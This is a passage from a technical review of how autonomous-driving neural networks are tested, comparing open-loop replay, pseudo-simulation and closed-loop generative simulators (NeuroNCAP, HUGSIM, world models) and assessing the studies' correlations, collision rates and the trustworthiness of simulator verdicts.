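If the error instead alternates between +1° and −1° at 20 frames a second, each frame turns the car by about 0.3° and the next turns it back, so the car moves only about 5 cm sideways in the same 1.4 seconds. The mean size of the error is 1° in both cases, so an open-loop test that reports only this mean gives both networks the same score. Runs of missed frames cause the same problem when testing detectors, but a steering error also changes the next image.

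Averaging the signed errors would separate these two networks, giving 1° for the first and 0° for the second. It would not separate the first from a third network, which has the same constant error but also steers back by 1° for every half metre that the car is off centre, and straightens up as the car returns. With the third network, the car settles half a metre from the centre and stays in its lane. The human driver in a recording keeps close to the centre, so the third network shows the same constant 1° error as the first. The two differ only in how they respond to views that the recording does not contain.

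### Three steering networks in both kinds of test

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) reports open-loop and closed-loop tests of three steering networks from the Udacity contest. It extends *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), which covered two of the three.

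They first checked whether simulated images could stand in for real ones by matching 92 simulated drives with stretches of real video that needed similar steering. For the network Autumn, the mean errors on simulated and real images differed by at most 2.5° in 95.6% of the pairs, compared with 96.7% for Komanda and 66.3% for Chauffeur. The networks' mean errors on the real video were only 0.9° to 1.4°, so a tolerance of 2.5° rules out only large differences.

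The main comparison used 90 scenarios generated from 32 attributes such as road shape, weather and traffic. In the open-loop test, the simulator drove the car correctly and the network predicted a steering angle for each image. A mean error of 2.5° or more counted as a failure. In the closed-loop test, the network steered, and the run failed if the car strayed more than about a metre from the centre of its lane.

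| Network | Passed both | Failed only open-loop | Failed only closed-loop | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 1 | 40 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 57 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 1 | 53 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 45.5% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. Across the three networks, 224 of the 270 closed-loop runs ended in a violation, and the open-loop test had passed 150 of those. In one such run, the network's error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors accumulating, as in the example of the constant 1° error.

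They also conclude that large open-loop errors always led to violations, but the table contains two exceptions. Both were very close to the thresholds, on roads too short for the car to drift further. The other 74 of the 76 cases, or 97%, ended in violations. But so did 77% of the runs that passed the open-loop test. These networks failed so often in the simulator that nearly any prediction of a violation would have been right most of the time.

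The number of disagreements depends on the thresholds. Ul Haq and colleagues derived the 2.5° limit from a car that drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. This fits a car travelling in a straight line 2.5° off course. If the front wheels are 2.5° off, the car follows a curve and drifts about 4 metres in the same time, and an error of 0.6° is enough to cause a one-metre drift. A stricter limit would have let the open-loop test catch more violations, but Ul Haq and colleagues report that many disagreements remain when they halve the limit. The rank correlation between mean error and distance from the lane centre, which needs no threshold, was also below 0.5 for all three networks.

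#### Looking for cases where the cheap test is enough

A closed-loop run took up to half an hour, so Ul Haq and colleagues searched for conditions under which a tester could skip it. An algorithm learned rules from the scenario attributes, such as "if the road is curved, the two tests give different results". The researchers then simulated more scenarios for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. The study used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

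No rule predicted agreement with an accuracy above 71%. The best one, for Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, had looked 90% accurate before the extra simulations, so that figure was partly luck. One rule for disagreement was much more accurate, as Autumn's open-loop and closed-loop results disagreed in 95% of the scenarios with curved roads. A tester can therefore recognise some situations in which Autumn's open-loop result is unreliable, but the study found none in which an open-loop result can safely replace the simulation.

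Tests of three steering-only networks in one simulator are a narrow basis for a general rule. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella have since published a replication and extension study, *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) cites. "Model level" refers to the network alone and "system level" to the whole vehicle.

### Views from beside the recorded path

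If the missing views are the problem, adding some of them to the recording should make an open-loop test more informative. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) had already found this in the CARLA simulator, in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 steering networks that differed in their training data, depth and loss function. They measured each network's squared steering error on recorded drives and the share of 25 trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. The simulator's expert driver supplied the throttle and brake.

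| Recorded data for the open-loop test | Strength of correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|
| One forward camera, undisturbed driving | 0.39 |
| One forward camera, with disturbances from which the expert had to recover | 0.54 |
| Three cameras, two of them facing 30° to the left and right | 0.77 |

The side cameras show roughly what a car sees when it points the wrong way, and the disturbed drives include the correct response to such a view. All three correlations cover only the half of the networks with the lowest open-loop error. Leaving out the worst networks narrows the range of scores, which usually weakens a correlation, so the correlation of 0.39 may understate how well the ordinary test separates good networks from very poor ones.

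Other error measures also helped, even with a single camera. The correlation rose to 0.61 with the absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes than the squared error, and to 0.65 with a measure that only classed steering as left, right or straight on. Codevilla and colleagues also tried adding up signed errors over successive frames, which would distinguish the constant 1° error from the alternating one. To their surprise, this did not improve the correlation, possibly because the sum still describes only errors on the expert's path, not how the network responds once the car has left it.

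Two of their networks had similar average errors, but one completed most trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The network that crashed had made a large error in a bend, but the error was too brief to affect its average much. So a brief error can also cause a crash if it happens where the car has to turn.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, criticizes earlier comparisons for rarely going beyond simple settings. It proposes an open-loop measure that needs neither detailed perception data nor predictions of what other road users will do.

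### Scoring a planned path by rules

Many newer driving systems output a planned path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle. The traditional open-loop score is the distance between this path and the one the human driver took. It penalises a safe alternative, such as overtaking a parked van a little earlier, but barely penalises a path that is 30 cm off and clips the van. A system can also score well without any data about the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple network that matched the best scores on a public dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration.

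NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded drives, checks the planned path against rules instead:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) ÷ 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1. A path that breaks no rule but makes only 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4) ÷ 12 = 0.92, while a path that leaves the road scores 0. The other vehicles follow their recorded movements whatever the car does, so the test is still open-loop.

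Wang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. Across seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the traditional distance error and the driving score. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1. The seven pairs of values printed in the paper give about −0.14 instead, which also supports the conclusion that there is no reliable link. NAVSIM's score had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight systems.

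This is a large improvement, but eight systems are too few to establish its size. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.90 from eight pairs is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.98. The two correlations also come from different sets of systems, with only three in common, and from two versions of the driving score. The closed-loop results come from a simulator and vary by about 5 points when the same system is rerun with different random settings.

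SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM results of the eight systems for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision. It ranked third in the overall NAVSIM score but fifth in closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which they say leads to penalties for driving too slowly. Their tables make this doubtful. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the systems that moved ahead of it in Bench2Drive, and the version of the driving score used for this comparison does not penalize slow driving. The cause could be accumulated error, the reactions of other traffic, or the step that turns a path into steering and braking commands, which NAVSIM does not test.

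Developers who compare versions of a single design may be able to rely more on open-loop results. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law within one family of networks. The relationship did not hold across families.

### Pseudo-simulation

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) supplements a test on recorded drives with generated views from positions near the recorded ones. Software renders these views from a reconstruction of the scene before the test begins, so it doesn't have to render new images during the test.

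1. The driving system receives a recorded frame and plans a path for the next 4 seconds. A simplified simulation, seen from above, moves the car along this path and gives it a score s₁, using an extended version of the NAVSIM rules.

2. The system then plans another 4 seconds from each of a set of prepared positions. These lie around the point that the human driver reached, spaced every half metre up to 2 metres to either side and every 5 metres along the road. Each new plan gets its own score.

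3. The second-stage scores are averaged with weights that favour positions close to where the first plan ended:

weight = exp(−distance² ÷ (2 × 0.1))

4. The final score is s₁ times this weighted average.

Suppose three prepared positions lie 0, 0.5 and 1 metre from the end of the first plan, and the system scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0 from them. With distances in metres, the weights are 1, 0.29 and 0.007. The weighted average is 0.83, and multiplying it by s₁ = 0.95 gives a final score of 0.79. The failure a metre away barely lowers the score, because the system's own plan would not have taken it there.

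Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation with the closed-loop simulator nuPlan, using 83 planners. The pseudo-simulation scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop results, compared with 0.83 for a single stage without the nearby positions. The corresponding values of R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, were 0.8 and 0.7. The traditional distance error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results, so most of the improvement over the distance error comes from scoring by rules, and the nearby positions add a smaller part. Pseudo-simulation needed about a sixth as many interactions as the closed-loop tests.

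These 83 planners received the true positions of all objects instead of camera images. The correlation supports the two-stage scoring, but it can't show whether the rendered views are good enough to test a perception system. The method covers only one step of drift, so testing an error that pushes the car a little further out every few seconds would require a third and fourth stage. The tool also discards prepared positions from which the car would already be breaking a rule.

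### What paired routes isolate

A crash in a closed loop is stronger evidence than a large open-loop error, but it is harder to explain. The car may have crashed because of the unusual obstacle the tester added, or because it handles that junction badly anyway. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) controls for this with 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. The routes in each pair have the same road, starting point and traffic, and differ in only one feature. For example, an animal replaces a pedestrian, or a parked car stands at an unusual angle.

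They tested seven learned driving systems, whose success rates showed an average relative drop of 22.8% when the feature changed. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data still completed 95.3% of the changed routes and 97.0% of the originals, so the changes had not made the routes impossible.

The pairs isolate the effect of one change on overall driving, but they do not identify the part of the system at fault. In one test where trucks blocked the entire road, the system TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive on at full speed, and it crashed. In another test, the same system got the orientation of a parked car wrong but sometimes steered around it safely. A tester who looked only at the crashes would blame perception in the first case and miss the perception error in the second.

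One of the seven systems, PlanT 2.0, receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so better perception would not have prevented its failures. Its success rate fell by 31.8%, more than that of any system with cameras. At roadworks, its combined score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than a blocked lane.

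A simulator's scoring can also create a failure. With snow or stickers on stop signs, the camera-based system SimLingo committed stop-sign infractions in 33% of cases, up from 6%. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, it still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, and CARLA counted this as an infraction.

### Cost, attribution and coverage

| | Open-loop replay | Pseudo-simulation | Closed-loop simulation |
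|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest, since many frames can run at once | About a sixth of the interactions of a closed loop, plus the reconstruction of each scene | Highest, since each frame has to wait for the last command |
| Attribution of a fault | Direct, to one network and one frame | To a plan made from a known position | Difficult without internal records or a paired route |
| Situations covered | Whatever someone has recorded | Recorded scenes, up to 2 metres to either side of the human's path | Whatever the simulator can produce |
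| Consequences covered | None after the first output | One step of drift | Growing errors, recovery and the reactions of other traffic |

Open-loop results can be easier to use for repairs. If a detector misses the pedestrian at dusk in a recorded frame, the developer knows which network to retrain and has the image to do it with. But a system can fail even when each of its parts passes its own test, so *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) treats faults in how modules work together as a separate target of system-level tests. A test of the detector alone would not have found the failure in Tempe, where the car had detected the woman and the failure arose in how the system used her changing classification to predict her path.

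Closed-loop testing also covers less than the table suggests, because time limits how many situations a tester can try. At half an hour each, 1,000 scenarios take nearly three weeks on one computer. Searches such as those in a generator's latent space may need thousands of images to find one failure, so running a full drive for every candidate is rarely practical.

### Searching where perception decides the outcome

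*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) combines open-loop and closed-loop tests to use the strengths of each. Falsification means searching for a case in which a system breaks a stated rule. The paper's example is an automatic emergency brake that relies on an image classifier to recognise obstacles.

1. The tester replaces the classifier with a perfect one and simulates the car from many starting speeds and distances. No images are necessary. Where the car breaks the rule even now, the fault lies elsewhere, for instance in the brakes.

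2. The tester repeats this with a classifier that is always wrong. Where the car still keeps the rule, a misreading seems to do no harm.

3. The remaining cases, safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one, form the region of uncertainty.

4. An image search looks for misreadings by the real classifier, using only images that belong to this region.

5. The tester simulates the full system, with the real classifier, on the cases that the search has found. If the car breaks the rule, the tester has a failure of the whole system. If not, the region is adjusted and the search continues.

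Suppose the car drives at 15 m/s, brakes at 7.5 m/s² and must stay at least 5 metres from a stationary obstacle for the next 3 seconds. It needs 15 metres to stop, so with perfect perception it is safe if the obstacle starts more than 20 metres away. Without braking it covers 45 metres in that time, so if the obstacle starts more than 50 metres away, the car is safe even if it never brakes. The image search can therefore focus on obstacles between 20 and 50 metres away. A misreading at 10 or 80 metres may be a real classifier error, but it does not affect whether the car stays 5 metres from the obstacle.

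For the image search, Dreossi and colleagues placed a car on a picture of a desert road and varied its position across the road, its distance and the brightness. They spread 1,000 test points evenly over these three dimensions and ran two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on the images. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, while Inception-v3 made fewer errors, including one surrounded by correct answers. Three dimensions leave out most of what a real camera captures, but the method does not depend on this search. A tester could use a latent-space search in step 4 instead, if the generator can keep the obstacle at a chosen distance.

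Step 2 assumes that an always-wrong classifier is the worst case, but a classifier that keeps changing its answer can do more harm. In Tempe, Uber's system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, which would not have happened with a constant wrong label. A case can therefore be safe with both an always-right and an always-wrong classifier, yet end in a crash when right and wrong answers alternate. Dreossi and colleagues also describe a version that omits step 2 and searches every case that is safe with perfect perception. This version includes the cases that step 2 misses, but its image search has to cover a larger region.

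## Generative simulators that respond to the vehicle

When a car under test brakes or swerves, its cameras can move to positions that recorded drives don't cover, so a closed-loop test of perception needs new sensor data after every action. Graphics engines can supply this data, but generative simulators learn to produce it from real recordings. One design reconstructs a recorded drive in three dimensions and renders it from new positions. The other, a world model, predicts the next frames from past frames and the car's actions.

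### One cycle in a reconstructed street

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UniSim*, turned a single recorded drive into a simulator that produces both camera images and lidar data. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, applied the same idea to camera-based driving models. One cycle of their simulator goes like this:

1. The renderer draws what the car's cameras would see from its current position.
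2. The driving model plans a path for the next 3 seconds.
3. A controller converts the path into steering and acceleration.
4. A simple vehicle model calculates the car's next position, and the cycle starts again.

If a car with 2.7 metres between its axles drives at 10 m/s and turns its front wheels by 5°, half a second later it points about 9° further to the side and has moved about 40 cm off its old line. The next images have to show the street from that new position and angle. The simulator stores each vehicle separately from the background, so a tester can also remove a vehicle or send it along a new path.

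NeuroNCAP's renderer is a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density, from which the renderer calculates how opaque the point is. To colour one pixel, the renderer follows the line of sight through it and mixes the colours of the points along the way:

pixel colour = sum over points of (colour × opacity × share of light that passes the points in front)

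If the first point has an opacity of 0.2 and the second 0.9, the first contributes 20% of the colour, the second 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and everything behind them 8%. Training adjusts the network until the rendered pixels match the recorded photographs. UniSim uses similar weights to average the distances along a lidar beam. At the edge of an object, this average can put a lidar point in the air between the object and the background.

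Gaussian splatting replaces the network with millions of soft, partly transparent ellipsoids, called Gaussians, each with its own position, size, colour and opacity. The renderer uses the same mixing formula but no longer has to run a network for every point. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reached 89 frames per second with this method, compared with 2.6 for NeuroNCAP's NeRF-based renderer on the same type of graphics card.

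### Why quality falls away from the recorded path

Photographs from a single drive don't fully determine the shape of a street. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above the road films a lane marking 10 metres ahead, and the reconstruction wrongly places the marking 12 metres ahead and 30 cm below the road surface. Both points lie on the same line of sight, so the error isn't visible in the recorded view. If the simulated car moves 2 metres to the side, however, the marking appears about 33 cm out of place.

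Zhou and colleagues reduce this distortion by forcing nearby patches of road to be almost flat. The constraint made images from views close to the recorded path match the real photographs slightly less well. Nobody photographed the street from the side, so the best available comparison for those views is with real camera images in general, and the constraint made the rendered images clearly more similar to them. A developer who chose a renderer by its match with recorded photographs would therefore have picked the worse one for closed-loop tests.

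Other vehicles cause a similar problem, since the recording car usually films them from only a few angles. Yang and colleagues represent each vehicle by a latent vector, so that a network can fill in its unseen side from what it has learned about other vehicles. Ljungbergh and colleagues mirror the visible side, and Zhou and colleagues insert cars photographed from all sides.

NeuroNCAP can't do any of this for pedestrians, because its renderer can only move rigid objects. HUGSIM also treats every moving object as rigid, so people can look blurred as they walk. This makes both simulators unsuitable for testing the case of the pedestrian at dusk, although both can test how a car responds to other vehicles.

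### NeuroNCAP's collision courses

Ljungbergh and colleagues based their tests on the crash-avoidance part of Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme for new cars. They took 14 recorded drives from nuScenes, a public dataset, and placed one vehicle on a collision course about 4 seconds before impact. In the stationary scenarios, the vehicle stands still in the car's lane. In the frontal scenarios, it drives towards the car in the same lane, so braking alone can't prevent the crash. In the side scenarios, it crosses the lane. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the vehicle's position, angle and speed.

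A run scores 5 if there is no collision. Otherwise

score = 4 × (1 − impact speed ÷ impact speed without any reaction), but at least 0

A car that would have hit the obstacle at 50 km/h and brakes to 20 km/h scores 2.4.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end models that also report the objects they detect. After planning a path, UniAD normally adjusts it to avoid places where it expects other objects to be, and they added a similar correction to VAD. They also tried a simple rule that keeps the speed constant but brakes if either model detects an object less than 2 seconds ahead. The middle columns give the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

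| System | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without correction | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 | 0.73 |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 1.84 |
| VAD without correction | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 | 0.66 |
| VAD with correction | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 2.75 |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 | 2.65 |
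| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 68.7 | 2.67 |

The car crashed about as often with the braking rule as with the corrected UniAD, but the braking rule scored much higher because the car hit the other vehicle more slowly. UniAD's correction moves each point of the path separately, and it sometimes made the car steer into the obstacle and speed up just before impact.

Later models have done better. The driving model in *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), which is built on a video generator, scored 2.38 in the frontal scenarios, compared with 1.44 for the corrected VAD. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang measured collision rates of 52.7% for SparseDrive, a newer end-to-end model, and 66.7% for UniAD, close to UniAD's original 68.7%.

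But *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives 28.0% for SparseDrive on the same benchmark before any extra training. Until someone explains the difference, results from different papers can't be ranked against each other. The benchmark is also less precise than its number of runs suggests, because the 2,000 runs in a full evaluation are slight variations on only 20 near-collisions, with 100 runs for each combination of scene and scenario type.

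### HUGSIM's longer drives

HUGSIM covers more varied driving, with scenes from four public datasets and four levels of difficulty. Easy scenarios have little traffic or replay recorded traffic, medium ones add vehicles that drive normally, and the two hardest levels include vehicles that try to hit the car. HUGSIM scores each moment of a drive using rules like NAVSIM's, but without the term for progress. The final score is the average of these scores multiplied by the share of the route the car completed.

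Zhou and colleagues tested UniAD, VAD and LTF, a camera-only version of the driving model TransFuser. LTF did better in the easier scenarios and UniAD in most of the complex ones, while VAD did worse than both. All three had difficulty even at the easy level. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) reports results for a newer model not trained on HUGSIM. Over 436 scenarios, the model completed 47.0% of the route on average and scored 30.1 out of 100. Dividing the score by the completion rate gives a momentary score of about 0.64 for the parts it drove, so its low result comes as much from unfinished routes as from unsafe or uncomfortable driving.

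### World models

A world model generates new frames from a few starting frames and the car's steering and speed, without needing a three-dimensional copy of the street. The driving system reacts to the new frames with another action, and the world model uses that action and the frames generated so far to generate the next ones.

DriveGAN, an early simulator that Yang and colleagues describe as a forerunner, generated driving video from latent vectors and control inputs, but its images lacked realism and changed inconsistently over time. DriveArena, a 2024 simulator, uses a video diffusion model that follows a given layout of roads and vehicles. Zhou and colleagues judge that it can show the street from positions far from any recorded path and vehicles from every side, which most reconstructions can't. However, its views from different cameras aren't always consistent, and it is too slow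 to run in real time.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced a much larger system, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera images and lidar data. A tester can control it through the car's driving actions, the layout of the road and traffic, and text that describes conditions such as the weather. This would let a tester stage events that no Waymo car has recorded. Waymo's announcement contained examples but no benchmark results, so outsiders can't tell how often its driving system behaves the same on generated and real data. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, presented a driving world model called GAIA-1 in 2023, and Nvidia introduced Cosmos, a platform of world models for robots and vehicles, in 2025.

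World models also make it harder to judge the result of a test. A reconstruction contains the exact position of every vehicle the tester has placed, so HUGSIM can detect a collision by checking whether two boxes overlap. A world model that receives only driving actions doesn't provide these positions, so the tester has to work out from the images where everything is. Controlling the layout helps if the images follow it, but they are no more certain to follow a layout than a text prompt.

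### Searching for collision courses

In a reconstructed street, a tester can search over the movements of traffic instead of latent vectors. Theocharous and colleagues automated this for scenes from nuScenes:

1. The tool picks a point that the recorded car will reach in 5 to 15 seconds.
2. It looks for starting positions from which another vehicle could drive to that point at 15 to 30 km/h, leaving out approaches from behind.
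3. It chooses a vehicle from the recording that the cameras have seen from the necessary angles.
4. A path planner finds a drivable route for that vehicle and times it so that both vehicles arrive together.
5. The tool calculates how the car could escape by steering or braking. It rejects a moving head-on threat if the car has no room to swerve.
6. The renderer draws the scene, a diffusion model repairs visible faults, and automatic checks and people remove bad results.

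The planner found a feasible path in 979 of 1,060 attempts. The tool selected 259 of these for variety, and 188 passed the final checks. Each accepted scenario took about 20 minutes of computing, including time spent reconstructing the 53 streets.

The method is limited as a test of perception. Its final checks verify that a detector can still find the inserted vehicle, so they may discard the scenes in which perception fails. The reported detection rates of over 95% are therefore partly a result of this selection. The rates also depend on distance, and at 25 to 35 metres SparseDrive detected the vehicle in 71.8% of unobstructed views and UniAD in 65.0%.

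The second limitation is that the search targets the human driver's path rather than that of the system under test. The "model-aware" study instead used a simpler copy of one driving model to generate scenes aimed at that model. Training on these scenes lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP from 37.5% to 19.2%, compared with 38.8% after training on untargeted scenes. This result concerns training rather than testing, but it suggests that a general set of dangerous scenes can miss a specific model's weaknesses.

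#### Traffic that adapts to the car

A prepared collision course also stops working if the car slows down early, because the other vehicle then passes before the car arrives. HUGSIM's attacking vehicles respond by planning again during the drive. Each one predicts where the car is going, generates many drivable paths and chooses the one with the lowest

cost = smallest distance to the car + λ × number of other vehicles it would come too close to

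In *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and let a central program change the speed, route or role of any vehicle so that the planned conflict still happens. They tried six types of scenario in CARLA, three times each, with two simple driving policies. Their program produced the intended conflict every time, while three other methods averaged between one and three successes out of three. They also check whether the conflict occurred, and only then judge the car's response. Otherwise, a car that brakes for no reason could pass a side-collision test without ever detecting the other vehicle.

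#### Changing one driver's behaviour

A vehicle that chases the tested car may behave as no real driver would. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, try to keep the danger plausible by starting from a safe recording and changing only the road user whose behaviour kept it safe, such as a driver who gave way. For vehicles whose paths cross, they find that road user with

danger score = relative speed ÷ (difference in arrival times + 0.5)

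A vehicle with a relative speed of 10 m/s that arrives 2 seconds after the car scores 4. Another with a relative speed of 6 m/s that arrives half a second after the car scores 6, so the tool chooses the second. A diffusion model then generates new paths for all the traffic. While the model removes the noise, the tool steers the chosen vehicle towards the crossing point and reduces the gap between the arrival times to zero. The other vehicles react in ways the model learned from real traffic.

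On 100 nuScenes scenes, this led to a collision in 22.7% of cases after 8 to 10 seconds. CCDiff, an earlier method, reached 12.3%, and its paths strayed slightly further from the recorded ones. But Jing and colleagues generated 16 versions of each scene with every method and kept the most dangerous. If the versions were independent, a collision rate of about 1.6% per version would produce the 22.7%. On a second dataset, the two methods caused the same number of collisions after 7 seconds, though CounterScene's paths stayed closer to the recordings.

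The choice of road user affected plausibility more than the number of collisions. When a vehicle was chosen at random instead of by the danger score, with everything else unchanged, the collision rate fell from 11.0% to 10.0%, and the average distance from the recorded paths rose from 0.72 to about 1.02 metres.

CounterScene generates movements on a map but no images. To test perception with it, a tester would have to pass its paths to a renderer such as HUGSIM's and check that the renderer can show the vehicles from the new angles.

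### Perception error or planning error

The most direct way to find out why a simulated car crashed is to rerun the scenario with the true positions of all objects in place of the detector's output. If the car now avoids the collision, a perception error contributed to the crash. If it crashes again, the planner fails even with perfect information, although the detector may also have been wrong. This substitution is easy in a modular system. In UniAD and VAD, however, the parts exchange long lists of learned numbers instead of object positions, so there is no obvious place to insert the true positions.

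Comparing different driving systems is a poor way to isolate the effect of perception. Rong and colleagues tested PlanT 2.0, which receives true positions, alongside two camera-based models, but these systems also plan differently, so a gap between their results could also come from planning.

Ljungbergh and colleagues also kept the models' detections and replaced the planner with the braking rule, the reverse of inserting true positions. In the stationary scenarios, the vehicle crashed in 9.6% of runs when the rule used UniAD's detections, and in 87.8% when it followed UniAD's own uncorrected path. So in at least 78% of runs, UniAD crashed even though its perception was good enough for a very simple planner to stop in time.

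The rule led to a crash in every other scenario, so it can't show whether the planners failed despite accurate perception there. For those scenarios, Ljungbergh and colleagues measured how often each model detected the other vehicle. At 15 to 25 metres, UniAD detected it in 97% of cases in the frontal scenarios, but VAD detected it in only 64% in the side scenarios, partly because VAD's detection range extends only 15 metres to the side. Their conclusion that perception was accurate is therefore well supported for UniAD and for stationary obstacles, but less so for VAD when a vehicle crosses. A detection also counted as correct if it was up to 2 metres off, which could place an oncoming car in the wrong lane.

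Theocharous and colleagues retrained only the planner in SparseDrive, freezing the parts that process images and detect objects. They gave the planner additional escape manoeuvres to choose from and trained it on 100 of their generated scenarios. SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, so perception had supplied enough information to avoid many of the earlier crashes. The size of the gain may be overstated, because they kept the version from the training round with the best closed-loop results, apparently on the same benchmark. UniAD's collision rate barely changed after similar training, from 66.7% to 65.2%, even though its open-loop error on the generated scenarios had fallen from 16.8 to 2.0 metres.

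After this training, SparseDrive also detected the other vehicle in 96.7% of cases, up from 93.5%, although its detector was unchanged. This is probably because the car drove differently and saw the vehicle from other positions. In a closed loop, bad planning can therefore cause a low detection rate as well as result from one.

If a model outputs its detections, a tester can also examine them in the moments before a crash. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which the models predicted free road ahead although the images showed none, which is a perception error. In other cases, the model detected the vehicle in front but did not react until that vehicle was very close, then turned sharply, which suggests a planning error.

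Some faults lie between the two, such as the one in Tempe. A rerun with the woman's true positions and a constant, correct label would have hidden that fault, and a tester would have blamed perception alone. A second rerun, with true positions but a changing label, would have shown that the system was designed to discard her earlier positions when the label changed.

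## Whether a generative simulator's verdict can be trusted

A car with good enough perception and planning can still crash in a generative simulator because the simulator got the street wrong. The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian at dusk and the car drives on. If the pedestrian fades out of the generated video before the car reaches her, the run ends without a collision and the tester records a pass. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, calls the first error a false alarm and the second false confidence.

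Even if its video looks realistic, a simulator can hide a real failure or create a false one if it lacks any of four other properties.

| Property | How a simulator without it can hide a failure | How it can invent one |
|---|---|---|
| The scene follows the car's commands | The view slows down although the car has not braked | The view keeps moving although the car has braked |
| Objects persist | The pedestrian vanishes before the impact | A van appears too close to avoid |
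| Dangerous outcomes occur when they should | Other traffic makes way for a car that should have given way | An ordinary encounter ends in a collision |
| The system under test behaves as it would on real data | A crisp outline makes the pedestrian easier to detect than a real one | A texture that no camera records makes the detector miss her |

### Following the commanded action

Developers often rate generated video by its Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A neural network reduces each video to a list of features, and FVD measures how much the features of a set of generated videos differ, as a whole, from those of a set of real ones, so lower is better. FVD does not depend on which command produced which video. A generator that swapped left and right turns could therefore produce the same mix of videos as one that followed every command, and get the same FVD.

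Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, measured both qualities in two driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips from nuScenes, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, and told each model to carry out the manoeuvre. A separate network then estimated from the generated video what the car had done.

| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
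| FVD | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos that show the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos that end within 3 m of the commanded end point | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested stretch with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looks slightly more like real footage, and its lead is larger (51.6 to 86.1) on a second visual measure that is more sensitive to faults in motion. But Epona follows commands much better, so a developer who chose by appearance could pick the worse simulator. One pair of models isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

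Both models did better than chance (12.5%), but both were poor at starting from rest and coming to a stop. That is a serious weakness in a safety test, where the result often depends on whether the car stops in time.

Oefinger and colleagues set the limit at 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane, so that the car would stay in its lane. This is generous, because a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of such a lane crosses the line after drifting only 0.9 metres. The limit also applies to the average error over the whole stretch, so an error that grows steadily can reach about twice the limit by the end. Even under this generous limit, the horizons are shorter than a NeuroNCAP test, which begins about 4 seconds before impact.

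On real video, the network's estimates of the car's path were off by 0.77 metres on average. Oefinger and colleagues also used existing videos for Vista but generated the Epona videos themselves, so the two sets came from different pipelines. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference of more than 2 metres.

### Objects that persist

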